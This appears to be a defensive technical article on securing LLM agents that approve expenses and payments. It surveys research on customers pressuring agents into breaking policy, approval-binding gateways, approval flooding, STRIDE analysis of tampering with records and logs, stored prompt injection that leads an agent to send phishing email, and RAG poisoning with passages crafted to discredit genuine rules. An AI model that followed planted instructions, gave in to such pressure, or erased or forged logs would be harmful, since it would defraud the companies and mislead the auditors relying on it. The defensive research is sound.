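| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
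| Qwen2.5-70B | 58.8 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The columns for four attempts matter because a dishonest customer can simply call again. The team ran each case n = 4 times. If c of those runs succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that gives in once in four runs has a rate of 25% for one attempt, 50% for two and 100% for four. A company that pays out on the fourth call has lost the money, however firmly the agent refused on the first three.

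GPT-4o broke the airline's rules in 70.0% of runs and the shop's authentication rule in 2.5%, a gap as large as any between models. This may be because the shop's rule requires a single step, which the agent has a tool for, while the airline's rules depend on facts a customer can lie about, such as the fare class. If so, a company can make its agent harder to deceive by writing rules that depend on records rather than on what the customer says.

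Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that only change the prompt. They told the agent that the policy outranks the customer, repeated the whole policy before each reply, or repeated just the relevant rules. Repeating just the relevant rules worked best, yet the CRAFT customer still succeeded in more than 80% of cases within four attempts. The tests used older models, and the attacker had the complete policy, which an outsider often lacks. When the team removed the CRAFT component that analyses the policy, the single-attempt success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70.0% to 55.0%.

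*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by simulating customers of an online shop who know neither the rules nor the agent's tools and have to discover the limits by talking to the agent. Each customer has a story, a persona and a series of tactics to try when the agent resists, such as urgency, a claim that another agent has already approved the request, or a demand to speak to a manager. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address, without the pre-approval the shop requires.

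The agent's instructions explicitly prohibit what the customer wants, so a vague rule cannot explain a violation. On average, these attacks raised the agents' failure rate by 17.53% compared with four other attack methods. The failure rate counts both agents that approve a prohibited request and agents that resist the attack but then refuse a legitimate request from the same customer.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested whether an attack is more likely to succeed after the attacker has behaved well. In a second set of tasks, the customer completes an unrelated, honest request and then starts the attack in the same conversation. This raised the failure rate by a further 17.01% on average across six models. The two defences they tried reduced failures by only 8.35% to 9.41%. Something similar could happen to the expense agent if an employee filed three correct train tickets before the doubtful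 hotel bill.

Banking agents face a similar problem with more at stake. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents in a simulated bank with 17 tools, 698 internal policy documents and callers who wanted something they should not get. The agents handled between 49% and 65% of 107 cases securely. A judging model passed an agent only if it met every requirement on a list, so the remaining cases are not all false payments. An agent can fail by missing the warning sign or by giving the wrong reason when it escalates to a human. Both researchers work for a vendor, LeanMCP, and they ran each case once.

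*FraudBench* includes cases where the right decision depends on earlier turns in the conversation, and these are more useful than its overall score. The bank allows transfers between two accounts with the same owner, but it should not allow one if the caller has just admitted that the money is somebody else's payroll. Similarly, an employee might tell the expense agent that a dinner was private, learn that the company does not pay for private dinners, and file it again as a dinner with a client. A check of the second request alone would find nothing wrong.

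The most effective kind of pressure depends on the setting. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent 100 manipulative messages from ten areas of customer service to five models and found airline support the easiest to exploit. That benchmark scores a single written reply and gives the models no tools, so it measures what a model promises rather than what it would change in a database. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) points to urgency. When agents had no mandate, urgent requests from employees pushed compliance with a rule towards zero for every model. Under an "anti-adversarial mandate", GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule at least 96% of the time under every other kind of pressure, but only 63% of the time under urgency, or 45% if the scenario included a small fine. Qwen 3.5 Flash always followed the rule under that mandate, so not every model has this weakness.

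All these customers are simulated. Real ones may be less patient than a language model, or more inventive, and a company has other ways of catching them, such as an accountant who checks unusual refunds. The rates are therefore better for comparing agents and rules than for predicting losses. Pai and Xian cite fraud losses of about $16–18 billion reported by US authorities for 2025, and note that AI agents did not cause them. Still, the figure suggests that agents with access to payments will meet many people who try to defraud them.

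### What a valid approval needs

An agent that never gave in to pressure would still need some way to tell whether an approval is genuine, and so would the payment system. The test can be stated precisely. Let x be an action that is about to run, such as "pay €900 to the hotel's account for claim 5117", let a be an approval record and let t be the current time. The approval is valid for this action if all five conditions hold:

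- approver(a) ≠ requester(x)
- amount(x) ≤ limit(approver(a))
- fingerprint(a) = H(x)
- uses(a) = 0
- t ≤ expiry(a)

The first condition is that the approver is not the requester. Comparing two names is not enough to check this, because the system has to know who really gave the approval. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify the owner by asking an account that might also have been compromised.

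Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent cannot produce it. A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat does not meet this condition, because the agent words the question and anyone who can write in the chat can answer it. The company has authorised the expense agent to approve small claims, but the manager has to approve the €900 claim through a channel the agent cannot write to.

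The second condition is that the approver must have authority over the amount. A manager with a limit of €5,000 cannot approve €20,000, even if the manager really did click the button. A limit on single payments is not enough by itself, because someone can split a large sum into smaller payments. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, split payments got through every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. The limits have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

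The third condition ties the approval to the exact action. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one digit of the text produces a different fingerprint. If the approval record stores the fingerprint of the payment that the manager saw, the approval no longer matches once someone changes the amount or the bank account. European payment law already requires a similar link for online payments. The authentication code must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) documents a simulated office system that lacked such a link, where a service accepted an approval without checking what it covered.

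The last two conditions limit an approval to one use and a set period. They matter even without an attacker. If the expense agent sends a payment, gets an error message and tries again, a reusable approval lets the hotel receive €900 twice. An expiry date stops the agent from using an approval that made sense in March but no longer does in September, because the trip has been cancelled or the manager has moved to another department.

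A valid approval can still be a mistake. If a manager reads an accurate description of a bad claim and approves it, the approval meets every condition on the list.

### Separation of duties between agents

Under an old accounting rule called separation of duties, whoever requests or prepares a sensitive action may not also approve it. The US standards body NIST lists it as control AC-5 in its catalogue SP 800-53. The rule forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, and it involves a colleague who may notice careless errors.

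The expense agent breaks the rule if it both prepares a large claim for payment and records the approval. The company could divide the work between two agents. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar division, with separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" and clear boundaries between them. They want more than one agent to approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person as well as the agents to approve actions with high stakes. They also insist that a system's designers or operators decide when it needs human approval, and that no agent may modify its own privileges.

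Whether a second agent adds any protection depends on how independent it is. Two agents that use the same model and read the same invoice are likely to be misled by the same planted sentence. If they share a service account, the first agent can write the second one's approval. In the procurement scenario, the other agents did not help because they had come to rely on the procurement agent's work. A second agent is more useful if it has its own login and reads the claim and the policy directly instead of depending on the first agent's summary. The login of the agent that prepares payments should then be unable to add approvals.

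Dividing the work among agents also makes errors harder to trace. The agencies describe another hypothetical case in which several agents together approve payments or update records and make an error. Each agent made a small decision within its own area and kept its own logs, so the company struggles to tell which one caused the error or who is responsible. The agencies recommend a unified log of everything the agents send to each other, which recovers some of what a single agent's log would have shown.

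### Testing approvals that name the exact action

How much the conditions help in practice depends partly on the software. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the programs that run agents and their tools, to see what happens after a runtime pauses for approval. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed exactly what the approver had accepted, and a fourth did so as long as nobody could write to its stored data. In the other four, the action could change after the approval.

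Five mechanisms also failed to enforce single use, because a used approval worked again if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. By the researchers' reading, no runtime produced a signed record that an outside auditor could verify. They note that developers can close several of these gaps with their own code. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already do better by tying the approval to the action.

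The team then built a system of its own, Agent Step-Up, to measure what each safeguard contributes. It works in five steps:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot control.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, stores it and calculates its fingerprint.
3. The gateway creates a card from the call itself, showing the amount and every recipient. If the agent has added an explanation, it appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
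4. The approver reads the card on a phone, and the phone signs the fingerprint with a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the device.
5. The gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway rejects them.

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that no action can run unless the approver accepted that same action. The proof assumes that the approver decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register a passkey, and that the phone signs the action it displays. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

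The experiments compared nine versions of the gateway, most of which left out one or more safeguards, in 27,108 scripted trials. They also used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious one from AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection. Every attempt to change or reuse an approved action succeeded when the approval was not tied to that action, and none succeeded against the complete system.

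Linking an approval to an action does not help if the approver has misunderstood the action. When the agent lied about its intentions and the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With the gateway's card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. The 3% figure assumes that the approver compares the card with the task perfectly. When a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the card. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%.

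The study also bears on whether one agent can approve another's request, because the approvers were 15 current language models. Each model judged 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the malicious requests when they relied on the requesting agent's description, and 98% when they relied on the card. Even the weakest model refused 90% with the card. The approving agent's source of information therefore mattered far more than the choice of model. An earlier study that Kodathala and colleagues cite also found that agents' justifications made monitoring models more willing to approve actions that broke a policy.

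The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none with the description. However, 88 of the 103 refusals were over placeholder text that the researchers had used for message contents in the test cases. Without those, the rate would be about 2%.

Showing the same card on the agent's own machine worked as well as showing it on a separate phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, no experiment gave the attacker control of that machine's display, which is the case in which a phone should help. The phone's signature also lets an auditor verify later that the manager's device approved the payment. A company with a limited budget should probably start with the fingerprint and an accurate card.

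The researchers designed both the system and the attacks on it, and each scripted scenario used a single technique, so a determined attacker might do better. The approvers were either language models or simple simulations with assumed error rates, and no people took part.

### Reviewers' fatigue

The missing human data matters most for fatigue, because a person who has approved forty correct claims in a row will not read the next one as carefully. Attackers already exploit this fatigue by sending repeated login requests to a phone until its owner accepts a login that somebody else started.

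An agent can do the same to a manager. If a manager approves each false request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong approval after n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, that chance is 27% after three requests and 88% after 20. Twenty requests is realistic, since in five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues examined, an agent could raise 20 pending approvals in a single turn. None of the seven runtimes where they could measure it limited such floods of requests.

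Limits on approval requests make flooding less successful, but they are not enough to prevent it. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In the simulations, flooding succeeded every time without these limits and between 45% and 60% of the time with them. Each request the limits still allow is another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

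Asking for approval less often might work better if the company asks about the right things. The team simulated sessions of ten tasks in which every request made the approver a little less careful. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action, 62% when it asked about none, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. But 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval, which nearly cancelled out the gain from a less tired approver. The ranking of the three policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody had measured in people.

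The expense company faces the same choice when it sets the agent's limit. Lowering the limit from €200 to €50 would stop the agent from approving a false claim for €180. But if half of the 1,000 monthly claims are for more than €50, managers would receive about 500 requests a month, and a false claim for €900 would be mixed in with hundreds of taxi receipts.

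## Tampering with records and logs, analysed with STRIDE

The expense agent's service account permits other changes besides a false approval. To look for them before an attack, the company can check each part of its system against STRIDE, a checklist of six threat categories.

### Drawing the system

Microsoft's method starts with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and outside systems, processes are running programs, data stores hold data, and data flows carry it from one element to another. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between a part the analyst trusts and one the analyst does not.

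The expense agent's diagram would contain:

- five external entities: the employee, the hotel that issues an invoice, the manager, the payment system and the auditor;
- two processes: the agent (the model and the software around it) and the database server;
- four data stores: the claims, the approvals, the policy documents and the audit log;
- seven data flows: claims and chat messages from the employee to the agent, invoices from the hotel to the agent, SQL statements from the agent to the server, rows from the server back to the agent, approvals from the manager to the server, approved claims from the server to the payment system, and log entries from the server to the auditor.

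The database server is separate from the stores because it is a running program, while the records are data. In a sample analysis, Microsoft (2009) similarly classifies the database program SQL Server as a process and files as data stores.

The diagram includes the auditor because every data store needs a reader as well as a writer. Microsoft illustrates this rule with an invented company that collects sales figures. The first diagram in that example had an analysis database that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned a reader. The expense company could leave out the auditor just as easily, since the agent can process claims without anybody reading the log.

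One trust boundary separates the agent from the employee and the hotel. Another should separate the agent from the database server, although it is easy to leave out because the company owns both. The flow between the agent and the database needs as much attention as an exposed one, because the SQL that the agent sends can depend on a sentence in a hotel's invoice. Microsoft's advice to spend less effort, though still some, on flows among trusted parts therefore doesn't fit here.

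### Going through the elements

Each type of element is subject to only some of the six STRIDE threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* (2007) matches threats to elements as follows.

| Element | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if it holds a log |
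| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

For the expense agent, this gives 2 × 5 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 55 questions, plus one about repudiation at the audit log. The next table covers the questions that depend most on write access and shows whether the agent needs each right for its work.

| Store | Write right | Possible change | Consequence | Property violated |
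|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | UPDATE of the bank account (excess) | Replace the hotel's account with an attacker's | The company pays the attacker | Integrity |
| Claims | UPDATE of the status (needed) | Mark an unapproved claim "approved" | The company may pay a claim that nobody approved | Integrity, authorisation |
| Claims | DELETE (excess) | Remove a claim before payment | The employee gets no money | Integrity, availability |
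| Approvals | INSERT (needed up to €200) | Add a €900 approval that no manager gave | The payment system finds a matching approval and pays | Integrity, authorisation |
| Approvals | UPDATE (excess) | Raise an approved amount from €90 to €900 | The manager appears to have approved €900 | Integrity, authorisation |
| Policy documents | UPDATE (excess) | Raise the €200 limit | The agent applies a false limit to later claims | Integrity |
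| Audit log | DELETE (excess) | Remove the entry about a changed bank account | The auditor cannot find out who changed it | Integrity, non-repudiation |
| Audit log | INSERT (needed) | Add an entry that blames someone else | The auditor suspects the wrong person | Integrity, non-repudiation |

If the company removed the excess rights and the database enforced the €200 condition on new approvals, the agent could no longer make six of these eight changes. It could still set a false status or add a false log entry, because its job requires the rights to set statuses and add log entries.

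A checklist can also reveal attacks that nobody had considered. In Microsoft's sales example, the analysis had overlooked protection against repeated messages until it reached a standard question about tampering with a data flow. Without such protection, a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a sales contest. Similarly, an employee might file the same train ticket twice.

### Why one event falls under several categories

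The false €900 approval violates two properties because it involves two elements. It is an elevation of privilege at the agent, because an employee with no right to add approvals used the agent's right to do so. It is tampering at the approvals store, where Microsoft's rules exclude elevation of privilege because a store only holds data and has no privileges to gain. If the entry also names a manager who never saw the claim, it involves spoofing too, because someone has posed as that manager.

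Altering a log adds repudiation to tampering, because it lets someone deny an action that the log would have proved. Repudiation can also happen without access to a log. In the sales example, a salesperson could submit revised figures that overwrite the old ones and then deny doing so. The expense agent's UPDATE right creates the same problem wherever the database keeps no history.

Microsoft advises analysts not to worry much about which STRIDE category a threat belongs to. For example, if someone removes a salesperson's computer from the list of approved systems, the salesperson can no longer register sales. This could count as denial of service, but Microsoft classifies it as tampering.

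Every STRIDE category that calls for a different remedy is worth recording. A company can address elevation of privilege by removing the agent's right to add large approvals. A history of each record helps against tampering, and a log that the agent cannot change helps against repudiation. A company that records a false approval only as "tampering" might add the history but leave the agent's right in place.

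### Deleted, edited and flooded logs

Attackers may target logs because they are the usual defence against repudiation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates on a company's devices. The company has given it broad write access to the file system for this purpose. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

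The insider tampered with the logs by having the agent delete them, without using hidden text or a technical trick. This was also an elevation of privilege, because only the agent had the rights to delete them. Anyone whose connections the firewall had recorded can now deny them. The agent needed write access only to the files that an update replaces.

An empty firewall log is easy to notice, so a more careful attacker would delete only the incriminating entries and leave the rest as a plausible audit trail. *Case Studies*, an online summary of examples from OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), calls this selective log manipulation. The expense agent could delete the entry about a changed bank account and keep a thousand entries about ordinary claims. If the entries are numbered consecutively, the gap would reveal the deletion, but the agent could instead use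 UPDATE to replace the entry's contents with something harmless.

Attackers can also hide an entry without changing or deleting it. *Threat Taxonomy*, from the same online guide as *Case Studies*, describes flooding a monitoring system with legitimate-looking entries so that investigators miss the important ones. In 2007, before LLM agents existed, Microsoft mentioned log flooding. Flooding requires only INSERT permission, which the expense agent needs for its work.

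The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. The expense agent writes its own log, so to follow the first recommendation the company would have to have the database server, or other software outside the agent, record each change instead. That log would be more credible because the agent could no longer choose what to record, but it would still show only the service account, not the employee whose text had led to the change.

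### Stored prompt injection

An attacker can also use a record to influence what an agent does later. In a stored prompt injection, the attacker saves instructions in a database field, and they take effect when an agent reads the field. This may happen weeks later, while the agent is working for somebody else.

Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, demonstrated this for the security company Trend Micro. The test used Pandora, an agent built for the research, with a sample database called Chinook. Pandora answers a question in four steps:

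1. The model works out what kind of question the user is asking.
2. The model translates the question into SQL.
3. The database runs the query and returns the matching rows, without the model's involvement.
4. The software puts the rows into a new prompt, and the model summarises them for the user.

In Park's scenario, an attacker writes text into a field that customers can fill in, such as feedback or delivery notes. When a customer service representative later asks for the customer's purchases, this text enters the prompt with the other data. The text contains instructions to ignore the model's previous instructions and write an email that looks like an internal IT security notice, with a link that appears genuine but leads to a malicious site. The attack takes effect in the last step, when the service, which can send email, sends the message to the company's staff.

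Pandora is a proof of concept, so it shows the attack is possible but not how often it would work against other agents.

A check for tampering might find nothing wrong with the record, because the customer had permission to fill in the field and the database stored exactly what the customer wrote. The attack also did not require the agent to have write access to the database. The agent only had to be able to read the field and send email.

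Write access lets an agent do more lasting damage. Suppose an employee files a €12 taxi claim and hides an instruction in the description to change the bank account on a large hotel bill. The expense agent approves the claim without acting on the instruction. At the end of the month, a second agent reads all the claims to prepare a report and follows the instruction. The audit log correctly shows that the reporting agent made the change, weeks after the employee filed the claim. If the expense agent also copied the description into the log, the instruction could reach any agent that the auditor uses to search the log.

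Park describes a variant for systems that search by meaning. The software converts each record's title into an embedding, a list of numbers, and caches it with the record's text. When a user's query is similar enough to a stored title, the system returns the cached text. An attacker who submits a post with a well-chosen title on some subject can therefore reach many of the people who ask about it. Altered policy text can reach an agent through the same kind of search.

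### How published analyses classify these threats

OWASP's guide includes an agent much like the expense company's. It decides on reimbursements, searches policy documents and has people review some of its work. *Case Studies* presents its findings as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. In one, somebody accidentally publishes the service account's credentials in a code repository, which would let an attacker bypass the agent. In another, a workflow fault lets the agent skip validation and go straight from gathering data to approving the claim. The agent may also approve a receipt once and flag it another time, because the model's output varies. An employee could exploit this by refiling a rejected claim until the agent accepts it.

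Some of these findings are hard to place in STRIDE because they involve no attacker. Posing as the agent with the leaked credentials is spoofing, but the agent might skip a validation step on its own. In the pattern that *Case Studies* calls the most dangerous, which also involves no attacker, the model invents an expense rule, the search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim.

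*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It lists 57 threats across five components and puts each in one category, with 22 under tampering, 16 under information disclosure and only one under repudiation. It classes prompt injection and altered data as tampering, and confused deputies and overbroad permissions as elevation of privilege.

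These counts depend on how finely the researchers divided each subject, so they do not mean that tampering is 22 times as likely as repudiation. The one repudiation threat is weak or missing logs, and the list has no separate entry for an agent that edits or deletes log entries. The researchers list overbroad permissions among the threats to data stores, although Microsoft's rules exclude elevation of privilege there. This conflicts with the rules less than it appears to, because the researchers group databases with tools and APIs, which are programs that can have privileges.

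Huang and colleagues also ranked the threats, which STRIDE alone does not do. They used DREAD, another Microsoft checklist, to score each threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, scored 46.5 out of 50. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to decide which faults to look for in the source code of agents that run on a user's own computer. They examined three trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside systems. At each one, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the step between them.

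This led them to split tampering into two categories. In prompt-side tampering, untrusted text enters the model's instructions or memory. In execution-side tampering, untrusted data affects what a tool does, for instance by changing a file path or a command. The code patterns differ, so a rule that finds one kind of fault would miss the other. In the expense agent, the hidden line in the hotel's invoice is a prompt-side problem, and a tool that accepts any bank account the model supplies is an execution-side one. The distinction is useful because the company can fix the tool even if some malicious sentences still reach the prompt.

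Zhang and colleagues also used the categories to write rules for finding vulnerabilities. They tested these on 217 published vulnerabilities that they had not used in writing the rules. The code-analysis program CodeQL found 75.1% with the new rules and 13.8% with its own extended set of security rules. The share found by a second program, Semgrep, rose from 21.7% to 66.8%. But all the vulnerabilities came from one agent, OpenClaw, and the rules produced many false alarms on current code.

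Zhang and colleagues left out denial of service, because it often appears only when a program runs, and repudiation, because they considered audit logs a separate matter. An agent that could erase its own log might therefore pass their audit. This limit is reasonable for a search of source code, but it doesn't suit a company that needs to know who changed a payment. Their table also lists privilege escalation as an example of spoofing, which shows how much the labels depend on the analyst.

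### Whether STRIDE suits agents

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* states an assumption behind the method, that the threats to a system stay the same as long as the diagram is accurate and the design does not change. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that agents do not fit this assumption because their trust boundaries depend on what the model does at run time. After a single message, an agent may read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the message can influence which ones the agent crosses.

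This objection is more serious for some agents than for others. The model chooses its actions, but only from those that its tools and the service account's grants allow, and the tools and grants stay the same until somebody changes them. An analyst can therefore draw every flow that the account permits, including those that nobody expects the agent to use. This is manageable for the expense agent, which has 16 rights on four stores. For an assistant with a browser, a mailbox and a command line, the diagram would connect almost everything to everything else and would be little help in deciding what to fix.

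Schneider (2026) raises a different objection in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, arguing that an analyst who checks each component separately can miss an attack that uses every component as designed. In his example, an office assistant has authenticated access to a mailbox, filters the documents it retrieves, restricts access to the model and checks permissions on its tools. Every component passes the review, but attackers could exploit a weakness like EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the user. Such an attack leads the system through legitimate steps until it leaks data.

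The taxi claim has the same structure. The employee is allowed to write a description, the reporting agent is allowed to read it, and the agent's account is allowed to change bank details. Each permission might look acceptable on its own.

Microsoft acknowledged this limit long before LLM agents existed, writing in its article that nobody could yet prove that individually safe components remain safe in combination, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners now call component-level analysis insufficient for agents and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines the system as a whole.

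One response to these objections is MAESTRO, which Ken Huang proposed for agents in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst lists the threats at each layer, then looks at how the layers interact. The expense company's claims belong to data operations and its audit log to evaluation and observability, where the listed threats include false monitoring data that hides an incident.

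Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it lacks the scope for threats such as poisoned training data. That example is not very convincing, because the MCP threat model classifies poisoned training data as tampering. His point about interacting agents is stronger, since none of the six categories prompts an analyst to ask what happens when one agent relies on another.

Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a code scanner called TITO and tried the scanner on an agent with five tools, including database queries and shell commands. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It also traced a path from the user's message through the model to the tools that had no permission check. Four medium-severity findings looked minor separately, but together they showed that nothing validated data between the user and the database. The agent also saved its conversations, so an injected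 instruction could affect later ones.

This is limited evidence for MAESTRO, because Leath and Huang are promoting their own tool and do not compare its results with a STRIDE review of the same code. A careful reviewer would probably have noticed the missing permission check and listed it as elevation of privilege. The instruction that persists in saved conversations is better evidence for following whole paths, because the damage appears in a different session from the attack.

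Schneider's answer is to start from a scenario. The analyst imagines, for example, a document with hidden instructions and follows its effects through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. The most dangerous paths then become attack trees, which show the attacker's goal and the steps that lead to it. A simple tree for the expense agent might look like this:

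- The company pays a false claim for €900. This requires both of the following:
  - A false approval exists because
    - the agent adds one, or
    - the agent raises the amount on a genuine one, or
    - someone logs in with the service account's leaked password and adds one.
  - The payment system accepts the false approval.

The tree helps the company compare remedies. Removing the agent's UPDATE permission blocks one of the three ways to create a false approval, while a payment system that could detect false approvals would stop all three.

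Schneider's method also includes a check meant to prevent data leaks. It looks for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a session that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An expense agent that cannot communicate externally would pass this check, even if a hotel's invoice could make it change a bank account. To find tampering risks, the company should look for sessions that combine untrusted content with write access to important records.

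Schneider presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling, and Huang would extend STRIDE's categories, so neither proposes abandoning STRIDE. The newer guides are incomplete as well. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identify several gaps in OWASP's guide, including unsafe escalation when agents delegate work to each other.

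A company has to repeat the analysis when the system changes, whichever method it chooses. TITO can compare the threats before and after each proposed code change and show developers only the new ones. If the expense company adds an agent that corrects bank details, its diagram will gain a process and several flows, and the original 56 questions will no longer cover the system.

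## Changing the policy documents that an agent consults

The expense agent retrieves passages from a policy knowledge base, a searchable store of policy documents. Someone who changes those documents can alter the agent's decisions without modifying a claim, an approval or the model.

### How an agent finds a rule

Agents commonly consult documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. For the expense agent, it would work like this:

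1. The software splits each policy document into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and saves both in an index.
3. When a claim arrives, it converts the agent's question, such as "Which claims need a manager's approval?", into an embedding too.
4. It adds the passages most similar to the question to the model's prompt.
5. The model reads these passages with the claim and decides.

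A common measure of similarity is the cosine. If e(q) and e(r) are the embeddings of the question and of a passage, both scaled to length 1, then

sim(q, r) = e(q) · e(r),

and the software returns the k passages with the highest values. Larger systems add further steps. Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, combined this kind of search with a keyword search, re-ranked the results with a second model and then filtered them for relevance, according to The Stack.

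All these steps select passages that match the question. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval systems optimise for relevance, not trustworthiness. A passage that gives the limit as €2,000 matches a question about the limit roughly as well as one that gives it as €200.

### What an altered limit exposes

Suppose someone changes the limit for automatic approval in the policy documents from €200 to €2,000. If 80 of the 1,000 monthly claims fall between the two amounts and average €600, 80 × €600 = €48,000 in claims each month would no longer go to the manager.

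The company would not lose all of this money, because most of the 80 claims are presumably honest and a manager would have approved them. If managers would have rejected four claims of average size, the company would lose €2,400 a month. The loss could grow if the person who changed the limit also files false claims, because a manager would no longer review a €1,900 hotel bill.

Someone who replaces the bank account on a single €600 claim can steal €600 and has to repeat the change for the next claim. An altered policy passage affects every claim for which the agent retrieves it, including claims from employees who know nothing about the change, until somebody corrects it. It is also harder to notice, because an auditor who compares one of these claims with the current policy will find that the agent followed the rule.

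The calculation assumes that the agent follows the document even though its own instructions also mention €200. This is plausible because a developer may tell the agent to use whatever limit is in the policy, to avoid rewriting the instructions after every policy change. The calculation also assumes that the database accepts larger approvals from the agent, as it does in the example.

### How a false rule enters the store

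An outsider may be able to add a document to those the agent consults. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* lists three entry points: an external source such as a partner's feed, a compromised internal source, and a user-uploaded file whose origin nobody checks. The outsider usually can't remove the genuine rule, so the agent may retrieve it alongside the added document and notice the conflict.

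An agent with write access to a policy document can edit the genuine rule. For instance, a hidden line in a hotel's invoice could lead the expense agent to change the spending limit. Unless another document repeats the old limit, nothing in the store then contradicts the new one.

Even without an attacker, an agent can save a wrong conclusion and later rely on it. Suppose it misreads the policy, approves a €250 hotel bill and stores a note that hotel bills up to €300 don't need a manager's approval. If its searches cover such notes as well as the policy documents, it may later retrieve the note and treat it as a rule.

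### Experiments with planted passages

Most experiments cover the first of these situations, in which an attacker adds a false text beside genuine ones. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) drew attention to the problem by reaching a 90% attack success rate with five malicious texts per question in a store of millions. The store's size offered little protection because the software retrieves only a few passages. But some of these tests retrieved five passages per question, so the attacker's texts could fill every place and leave the model with no genuine text to use.

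A single planted text can be enough if it discredits the genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes planted passages that attribute the correct answer to many outdated sources and claim that the latest data confirm a different one. For the expense agent, such a passage might say that older documents still mention €200 but the current limit is €2,000. Companies update their limits, so the agent has no obvious reason to distrust the passage.

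In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested how much the design of the system matters. The test used one model, GPT-5-mini, and 921 factual questions. For each question, Korn planted one false passage in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Some of these passages simply stated the wrong answer. Others began with the question, so that the search would find them, and called the correct answer outdated.

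The table gives attack success rates in percent. It covers only questions that a system answered correctly before the attack and where the false passage reached the system.

| Design | Plain passage | Crafted passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate among ten model instances, one per passage | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Model that works through whole articles by writing code | 16.1 | 24.4 |

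The crafted passages reached the model almost every time, while the plain ones reached it for about 61.5% of questions in the first three designs and 94.5% in the last.

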